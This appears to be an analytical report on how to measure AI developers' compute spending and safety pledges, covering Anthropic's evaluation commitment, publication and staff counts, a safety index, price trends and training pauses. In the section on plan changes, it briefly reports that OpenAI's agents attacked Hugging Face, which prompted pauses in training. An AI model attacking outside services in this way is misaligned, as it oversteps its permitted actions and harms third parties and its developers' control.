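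| Average yearly commitments to the end of 2030 | $106bn | 0.2% |

The last two rows fit the agreement best because they cover years in which Anthropic expects to spend the money. The 2.7% in the first row compares a sum for 2026–2031 with a compute bill from before the agreement existed. Anthropic would have to spend about $2.9bn a year on evaluation to reach 2.7% of $106bn, so quoting the first row probably overstates the promise more than tenfold relative to the company's future compute.

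These percentages cover only the $200m for independent evaluation, and most of Anthropic's safety work is internal. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the company listed teams for alignment science, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming and safeguards. Their salaries and computing would be additional to the $200m. If they cost $1bn a year, to take an invented figure, Anthropic's total safety share at the third-quarter rate would be 3% rather than 0.5%.

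The denominator is also incomplete, because it covers compute but not salaries, offices or marketing, while much of the $200m will presumably go to paying people. The table still shows how the two sums compare in size, and it gives a rough minimum for safety spending relative to compute if Anthropic spends the money evenly.

### Sums from other developers

Few developers have given a figure for their safety spending. OpenAI and its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, have announced two sums, both recorded by the Future of Life Institute.

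| | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least $1bn | Five years from September 2026 | Capacity for independent evaluation |
| OpenAI | $7.5m | Announced in February 2026 | Outside research on misaligned AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1bn | Twelve months from March 2026 | Several areas, with "AI resilience" a core one |

The OpenAI Foundation's $1bn is the first instalment of a $25bn commitment with no end date. The commitment covers curing disease and technical solutions to AI resilience, which includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. The $1bn is due by late March 2027, so it is the first of these sums that anyone can check. However, the Foundation hasn't said how it will divide the money between health and AI, so it could spend the full $1bn on time with only a small part going to safety.

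OpenAI gave $7.5m to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute set up for independent research. That equals 0.015% of the company's $50bn compute budget for 2026. The figure leaves out the safety work OpenAI does itself, so it isn't the company's safety share. Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have announced a comparable sum.

### Counting publications

Without a past spending figure, a checker might try to estimate safety effort from what companies publish. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) did this for three developers. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021–2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. He gave the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probability that each was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability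 to yes or no and fitted a trend line for each company.

The share of publications about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind, and falling at Anthropic. Finke called Anthropic's decline the biggest surprise, given the company's reputation for putting safety first. He concluded that someone judging only by recent output might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally.

The method has several weaknesses. A title doesn't always show what a paper is about, and rounding counts a paper with a 51% chance of being about safety as a full safety paper and one with a 49% chance as none. A short post also counts as much as a paper that took a large team a year. The samples are small, with Anthropic's 86 posts averaging about 17 a year. If half of a year's 17 posts were about safety, chance alone could easily move the measured share by 20 percentage points in either direction.

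Readers of Finke's cross-posted version found bigger problems. The count left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes many of its safety results. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share compared with companies that do no such work. Finke agreed to add the alignment blog in a later version.

The most serious objection is that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a company runs 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects, and publishes 15 of the safety projects and 5 of the capability projects. Safety would be 75% of its publications but only 20% of its projects. If the company published 30 capability projects the following year, perhaps to advertise a new product, the published safety share would fall to 33% with no change in its research.

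Finke thought that successful capability results would still be published after a delay of about six months, but a commenter replied that leading developers hardly ever share them. Anthropic describes training information as commercially sensitive, which supports the commenter. Finke also suggested that Anthropic's decline might only mean that its product teams had become more vocal. He described his count as an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to the question, which is about right. He proposes counting research papers instead of blog posts and weighting them by number of authors, which would be better but would still miss unpublished work.

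### Counting staff

A staff count includes people whose work never appears in public, but companies seldom provide one. The Future of Life Institute asked developers how many full-time technical staff worked in teams focused mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but didn't give their sizes. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from bypassing a model's restrictions.

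The survey counted each person once, under their main team. This prevents double counting, but the safety total leaves out an engineer who spends two days a week on safety and fully counts a safety researcher who spends two days a week improving a product. Two companies that do the same amount of safety work could report very different numbers if one has a separate safety department and the other spreads the work across its product teams.

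A count also has to be compared with a total to show whether safety's share of the work is growing. OpenAI's safety workweeks rose 77% during 2026, which would increase safety's share if the rest of its research staff grew by 40% but reduce it if they doubled. OpenAI hasn't published how much the rest of its research staff grew.

Staff numbers are an especially poor measure of research that needs a lot of compute. If each of the Superalignment team's roughly 25 members had cost $1m a year, the team's payroll would have been $25m a year. On the reading that best fits OpenAI's announcement, the compute it pledged would cost about $440m a year, so payroll alone would have left out more than nine-tenths of the combined cost of staff and compute.

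### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety about twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within an area. It averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six results.

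| | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and the institute calls OpenAI's grade a C+ in one place and a C in others. The scores are a better basis for comparison, though an average of a few experts' opinions probably isn't accurate to two decimal places.

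None of the 37 indicators measures safety spending. The closest are published safety research and support for outside researchers. A company could double its internal safety budget without changing its score, and it could raise its score by publishing its whistleblower policy, which costs little. Spending may not matter much for the index's purpose, which is to assess practices, but Anthropic's C+ is not evidence that it spends more on safety than OpenAI does.

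The scores also partly reflect how much a company discloses. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and answering is one of the indicators. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have given the experts more to reward. The effect of answering can't be very large in every case, since Z.ai answered and scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. The institute acknowledges that it can't always tell poor transparency from poor safety, and that it has to assume official company reports are truthful.

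The institute and its panel aren't neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. A different panel might have given that argument more weight, but it would probably still have ranked companies with detailed safety policies above companies with none.

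The index's record of what happened to earlier pledges may be its most useful part for checking new ones. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause work on more powerful models if its safety procedures fell behind. In 2026 it replaced this with a promise to delay development only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened similar promises. These changes show that developers revise their safety promises when competition increases, so a checker should save a copy of the original wording. They don't show that Anthropic will spend less than $1bn on evaluation, because the earlier promises were about conduct, not money.

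### What counts as safety work

All of these measures depend on which work counts as safety. The table shows how much this choice matters for a hypothetical company with a $1bn research budget.

| Type of work | Cost | Safety share if this and all rows above count |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability research | $30m | 3% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | $50m | 8% |
| Filters against misuse | $70m | 15% |
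| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | $100m | 25% |

The company could truthfully report any share from 3% to 25%. If it counted the first three rows one year and all four the next, its safety share would appear to rise from 15% to 25% without any extra spending. Even the first row is open to dispute. One of the index's experts argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". A commenter on Finke's article claimed that no AI company does any safety work that could prevent a catastrophe, which would put the share at zero.

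Others would add more rows. OpenAI's survey answers describe tests of how its models respond to users in emotional distress, along with a $2m grant programme for research on AI and mental health. This is safety work in the ordinary sense, but it has little to do with keeping control of very powerful systems, the subject of OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

One possible test would exclude work that the company would do anyway for commercial reasons. That would rule out most of the last row of the table, because most customers won't buy a model that ignores instructions. The test has some appeal because a pledge is supposed to change what a company does. But it relies on guessing motives, and it would exclude useful work just because it was also profitable.

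A more practical solution is to report separate totals, as with OpenAI's pledge, and keep the categories the same each year, so that a company couldn't improve its figure by reclassifying a team. An outside evaluator could check whether the descriptions of a sample of projects match the work.

### A third of the research budget

A developer's safety share would also need a standard to compare it with. The best-known proposal is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which a group of AI researchers led by Yoshua Bengio and including Geoffrey Hinton released as a preprint in October 2023 and published in *Science* in May 2024. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

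Their main reason was the imbalance between safety and capabilities research. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, while companies were spending heavily to make AI more capable. They also argued that several safety problems, such as supervising systems with more knowledge than their supervisors, need research breakthroughs, which take time. If capabilities improve faster than safety research, developers could build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them.

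The proposal sets a share of the research budget, so the required amount would change as that budget changes, unlike under OpenAI's 2023 pledge. The research budget excludes the cost of serving customers. The range of spending that counts toward the share is broad, because "ethical use" could include work on fairness or privacy that a narrow definition of safety would exclude.

One objection is that the exact fraction is arbitrary. The researchers' reasons for spending much more than companies do would support a quarter or a half just as well. But the choice of fraction matters little if developers spend far less than any of the three.

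A more practical worry is that developers could meet the target by relabelling other research as safety work. The invented company above already reaches 25% on its widest definition and could reach a third by reclassifying another $83m of research. A strict rule would give every developer a reason to do this, so the target would need an agreed definition of safety spending and someone to audit the figures.

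It's also unclear whether safety researchers could use that much money well. Most of a large developer's research budget pays for compute, and some safety work needs relatively little of it. But OpenAI's Superalignment team repeatedly asked for more compute than it received, so at least one team could have used more.

Finally, a developer that moved a third of its research budget to safety might fall behind competitors that did not. This is a good argument for applying the rule to every company at once, which would probably require a law. It is a weaker argument against the target itself, since Bengio and his co-authors wanted safety to catch up with capabilities.

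Anthropic's research and development budget for the first half of 2026 was probably about $9.7bn. A third of that is $3.2bn, or about $6.5bn a year, roughly 32 times the $200m a year it expects to invest in independent evaluation. To reach a third, its internal safety work would have to make up nearly all of the difference. A third of OpenAI's audited research and development costs for 2025 is $6.4bn, more than four-fifths of its 2024 research and development spending.

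## How changing prices and capabilities affect the comparison

OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending is growing so fast that a comparison with past spending depends heavily on how old the past figure is. The comparison also depends on chip prices, what developers use their chips for and how good their models become, all of which can change a great deal over a five-year projection.

### How baselines age

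If spending grows *g*-fold a year, a baseline *L* years old is too low by a factor of *g* to the power *L*. Anthropic spent $8.945bn on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33bn a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. At this 3.84-fold annual growth, a baseline is too low by a factor of 1.4 after three months, 2.0 after six months, 3.8 after a year and 14.7 after two years.

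A baseline's age is the time from the middle of its period to the middle of the period it is compared with, so a total for 2025 is already half a year old when the year ends. The table applies this to the $70.7bn of Anthropic's commitments that fall due in the year to September 2027.

| Baseline | Yearly rate | Age in years | Commitments ÷ baseline | Baseline adjusted for age | Commitments ÷ adjusted baseline |
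|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $7.3bn | 1.75 | 9.7 | $77bn | 0.9 |
| First half of 2026 | $17.9bn | 1 | 4.0 | $69bn | 1.0 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $39.6bn | 0.625 | 1.8 | $92bn | 0.8 |

Before the adjustment, the commitments are 1.8 to 9.7 times past spending, depending on the baseline. After it, by all three baselines, Anthropic has committed to about what it would spend if its compute costs kept growing at the same pace.

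The adjustment assumes that past growth continues, which is often what is in dispute. A ratio near 1 means only that a plan continues the trend. It doesn't show that the company can pay for the plan or that suppliers can deliver the chips.

The adjustment also becomes unreliable quickly as the period lengthens, so it is useful for a year or two ahead but not for a total that runs to 2030. Anthropic's compute cost in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.8 times the cost a year earlier. Using that rate instead of 3.84 raises a one-year adjustment by a quarter but a four-year adjustment by a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year. Applied to the $50bn budget for 2026, that rate gives about $4tn in 2030, more than ten times the revenue OpenAI projects for that year.

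### What a dollar of compute buys

The amount of useful work a compute budget buys depends on the hourly price of chips, their utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieve) and *algorithmic efficiency* (how little calculation a task needs). Algorithmic efficiency improves as researchers find better methods. Together with the seller's profit margin, these three factors determine the *price of a fixed capability*, such as the price of reaching a certain score on a test.

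Changes in prices and capabilities can affect the comparison in opposite directions. For example, a developer might double its budget while chip prices rise 30%, utilisation falls from 30% to 20%, and better methods cut the calculation each task needs by two-thirds.

| Measure | Change from the first year |
|---|---|
| Dollars | 2.0 times |
| Chip-hours | 1.5 times |
| Operations performed | 1.0 times |
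| Work, measured by what the old methods could do | 3.1 times |

All four rows describe the same company, which could truthfully claim to have doubled its effort, tripled it or kept it flat.

Utilisation can change this much when a developer changes the kind of training it does. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for *pre-training*, in which a model learns from large amounts of data, but only 5–20% for reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets feedback. At the midpoints of these ranges, a dollar buys half as many operations in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. Denain and Wu's appendix instead gives 1–10% for reinforcement learning, so these estimates are unsettled.

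In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes of falling prices. They found that the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 5.3-fold a year. For *open-weight* models, which any company can download and run, it fell 4.6-fold. Competition should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of running them, so their trend mostly reflects technology. Hardware of a given performance got about 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves a factor of 3.2 a year for better algorithms.

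On competition mathematics problems, the same calculation gives a 3.3-fold fall from algorithms, although the total fall was 11.7-fold. Shrinking profit margins may explain some of the difference. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that better training methods and data also cut the cost of developing a model about threefold each year. A threefold yearly gain from algorithms is therefore a reasonable working figure, though the statistical range for the science questions runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

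### Falling prices and rising bills

Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper differ enormously. The table adds estimates from Epoch AI's study of six benchmarks and from two papers on token prices, Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) and Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). Developers usually charge by the token, which is a short piece of text.

| | Period | What the estimate prices | Yearly fall |
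|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About three years to early 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 – November 2025 | Running a whole benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 – July 2026 | Tokens at a given capability, across the models on sale | 1.7-fold |
| Du | 2020–2026 | Tokens from low-priced and mid-priced models | 1.9- and 1.6-fold |

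The estimates differ partly because they count different models. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model saves the most. But Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above each of two capability levels, and those prices fell only 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold a year, so the choice of models can't explain all of the difference.

How fast prices fall probably also depends on the period. Epoch AI found the steepest falls in the latest year of its data and doubted they would last. Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026. The difficulty of the task matters as well. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

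Price per token is also a poor measure of the cost of completing a task, because newer reasoning models generate many more tokens before they answer. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task and reported a result in the first public version of the paper, but withdrew it in the November version because the data were not enough to support it. Two of the three estimates show the price rising and one shows it falling, and all are compatible with no change. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. Gundlach and colleagues counted the tokens used on each benchmark, so their evidence on cost per task is better.

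Gundlach and colleagues also found that running the best available model on their benchmarks got 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. This can happen even while prices fall. If the price of a given amount of computing falls tenfold, but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much computing, the best result costs ten times as much as before. Developers compete to have the best model, so their spending can rise while every existing capability gets cheaper.

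For this reason, a checker shouldn't use the price of a fixed capability to adjust a compute spending projection for inflation. In one spending path that fits OpenAI's July plan, the company spends $280bn on compute in 2030. If prices fall at Zhu's rate, that sum would buy as much capability as $2.2tn buys in 2026. If prices fall fivefold a year, it would buy as much as $175tn buys in 2026, which is more than the world's annual economic output. Neither figure helps a checker judge whether OpenAI will spend $280bn.

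### Shortages

Chip prices can also rise if demand outgrows supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the cost of a unit of compute is falling fast, but usage is growing faster, so even record spending doesn't meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives an informal estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

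Anthropic warned investors that it needed more capacity than some of its cloud partners would provide, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics confidential IPO filing reveals USD 80.7 billion H1 loss*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* adds that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly regard Anthropic as a competitor. Anthropic didn't disclose the premium it paid for the $5.0bn of short-term compute it used in the third quarter of 2026. If the premium was 50%, about $1.7bn of that sum bought no extra capacity.

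Parts also get more expensive. Epoch AI found that memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. This is partly because newer chips carry more memory, but Amazon and Microsoft both attributed part of their higher capital spending to component prices.

A chip shortage can raise or lower spending. A company may meet its spending projection but get less computing than it planned because prices rose, or it may fall short because it can't buy enough chips. The dollar figure alone doesn't show whether a company that underspent changed its plans or couldn't get the chips.

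### Why GPT-5 took less training than GPT-4.5

Each whole-numbered GPT model before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before it. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in method.

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for *post-training*, the later stage that improves a model's behaviour and skills. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training far more productive, especially for models that reason step by step. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, a developer that once needed $200m of pre-training and $2m of post-training could now get the same performance from $20m of pre-training and $2m of post-training.

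OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, more suitable training data and more time, and competitors were already ahead in areas such as coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI instead pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much this influenced the decision.

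OpenAI's total compute bill rose from $6.8bn to $16.3bn in the same period. If GPT-5's final run cost half as much as GPT-4.5's, a forecast that scaled the total bill in proportion to the cost of the largest training run would have given $3.4bn for 2025, about a fifth of the actual figure.

The older pattern fails in the other direction, by overestimating the cost. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40m, so a hundredfold increase in compute would have put GPT-5's at around $4bn, before allowing for cheaper chips. That is about ten times the central estimate for GPT-4.5, which probably took more compute than GPT-5.

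The relationship may change again. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up most of the cost of a run. OpenAI's researchers have also started using large amounts of compute to run coding agents. The value of the work they give to these agents has recently doubled roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A year at that pace would be about a 4,000-fold increase, so it can't last long. This spending is for research but consists of running finished models, so a checker who divides compute into "training" and "inference" could easily put it in the wrong category.

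### When better models change the plan

Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50bn infrastructure plan, more than five times its annualised revenue, which was then below $9bn. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses the plan as a case study. By the third quarter of 2026, annualised revenue had reached $67.8bn, so $50bn was less than nine months' revenue. Much of the financing had come before revenue rose sharply, so investors were betting on growth that past accounts didn't yet show.

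A checker can separate the effect of revenue from other causes of overspending by using log ratios:

ln(spending ÷ forecast spending) = ln(revenue ÷ forecast revenue) + ln(spending per dollar of revenue ÷ its forecast)

Early in 2026, OpenAI expected revenue of $30bn and outgoings of about $55bn for the year. By December it expected $35bn and $80bn. The log ratio of the two outgoings forecasts is 0.37, of which higher expected revenue accounts for 0.15, or about 40%. The other 0.22 comes from higher expected outgoings per dollar of revenue. OpenAI may have earned the extra revenue only by renting the extra chips, so the calculation doesn't show cause and effect.

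More capable models can also lead a company to stop work. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a wider pause, covering other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

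A company that underspends because it stopped unsafe work has arguably done what a responsible developer should, but someone who knew only the spending figures might count this as a failure to carry out the plan. A checker should therefore record any pauses beside the score.

The effect of a pause on the 2026 figures is probably small. Two weeks of a $50bn yearly budget is $1.9bn, and research took only about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. OpenAI also has to pay for take-or-pay capacity even if the chips are idle. A pause therefore reduces computing more than spending, unless it leads the company to postpone new contracts. OpenAI's expected spending for 2026 rose over the year, so if caution did reduce spending, other increases more than offset the reduction.

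A pause can distort the safety share too. If a developer uses 100 units of compute, 5 of them for safety, and then stops other work that used 20 units, the safety share rises from 5% to 6.25% with no extra safety research. If it gives the idle chips to its safety teams, the rise reflects a real increase in safety research.

### Safety work per dollar

The amount of safety research a dollar buys can change as well. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, for example, are AI agents meant to do some of the work of human safety researchers. Suppose a team costs $20m a year and completes 40 studies. If half the money goes to agents that can complete a study for $50,000, the team finishes 20 studies by the old method and 200 by the new one, which is 5.5 times as many studies as before on the same budget.

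If AI agents let developers run more safety studies for the same money, past safety spending would be a poor guide to how much a new pledge will achieve. More studies wouldn't necessarily mean that safety research was catching up, because the same agents can speed up work on more capable models. The number of studies also doesn't show whether the agents' studies are as good as people's.

Automation can also make safety spending look higher than it is. Epoch AI valued the work of OpenAI's coding agents at the prices outside customers pay, which include the developer's profit. A company that valued its own safety agents' work this way would count its usual profit margin as safety spending.

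### Benchmarks as a test of a budget

Benchmark scores are a limited guide to whether a developer's budget is adequate, because models now reach the top of many tests soon after the tests appear, and further improvement then barely shows. In Zhu's data, the best models were within five percentage points of the maximum score on three benchmarks and within ten points on six.

Zhu stretches the scale near the top to allow for this, as do Gundlach and colleagues. Both use the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). On that scale, going from 90% to 95% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 68%. The correction can't help once most of the remaining errors come from faulty questions.

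Models may also have seen the test questions during training. Zhu could check nine of the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones, and six showed signs consistent with this. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models but greatly changed the estimated gaps between them. With one method, the estimated yearly fall in prices went from 59% to 32%. Benchmarks can therefore be reliable enough to show which model is better but much too unreliable to show how much improvement a budget bought.

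Scores also don't show how much a developer or user spent to get them. Gundlach and colleagues found that, for models offering the best score at their price, yearly progress on GPQA Diamond is about half as large when they hold the cost of running the test constant.

Capability scores can be misleading when used to judge a safety budget. A higher score may mean that the developer needs to spend more on safety, because a more capable model can do more harm. Tests of how well safeguards work would be more relevant, though they can saturate too.

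### What the remedies cost

Using recent figures reduces the problem of data going out of date. The capital spending that Epoch AI tracks was $140.6bn in the last quarter of 2025, 10% below the next quarter's $156.1bn. In February, with that next quarter already under way, Epoch AI projected $155.1bn for it, an error of less than 1%.

Rates measured over short, recent periods are unstable. Two months account for half of the price fall that Zhu measured over a year and a half, and starting the period one month later lowers the yearly fall from 40% to 35%. Revenue growth also varies with the period chosen. According to Epoch AI (2026), the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 7.5-fold in the first part of 2026. One more year of growth from the $105bn they had reached by August 2026 would give $326bn at the slowest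 of these rates and $788bn at the fastest. It is safer to calculate a result with both the latest quarter and the latest full year, and to distrust any conclusion that depends on which one is used.

Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure, but it often leaves a question unanswered. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI's range lies almost entirely inside that one, so nobody can say with confidence which company had more computing power.

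The width of a range also depends on whether the errors are shared. Suppose a checker adds up ten training runs of equal cost, each uncertain by 50%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the total is uncertain by only about 16%. If they all come from the same wrong guess about chip prices, the total is still uncertain by 50%. Denain and Wu allowed for this by simulating the costs 50,000 times, using the same chip price and utilisation for every model within each simulation.

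Keeping separate series for dollars and computation prevents a price rise from looking like growth in capacity. But the computation series needs much more data, and counting chips isn't enough. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, rose by about 65%, while their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. Outsiders need to know the mix of chips or the electrical capacity of the data centres, and Anthropic's prospectus gives neither.

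A checker can score an estimate again whenever better evidence appears. Before Anthropic published its accounts, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1bn for research and $2.7bn for everything else. The total of $6.8bn was 7% below the $7.3bn reported from the prospectus drafts. In 2025, Epoch AI also projected that OpenAI would spend $9bn on research compute that year. This was fairly close to Epoch AI's later estimate of about $8bn, though neither figure comes from published accounts.

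Rescoring takes work and makes results less stable. Zhu's first version reported that prices had fallen 52% a year, but its August 2026 prices came from a different source than the earlier ones. Ending the series in July cut the figure to 40%. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price hadn't changed. The correction clearly improved the estimate, but anyone who had already used the 52% figure had to redo their work. A checker who revises scores should keep the old ones, with their dates and the reason for each change, so that readers can tell whether the company's spending changed or only the evidence did.
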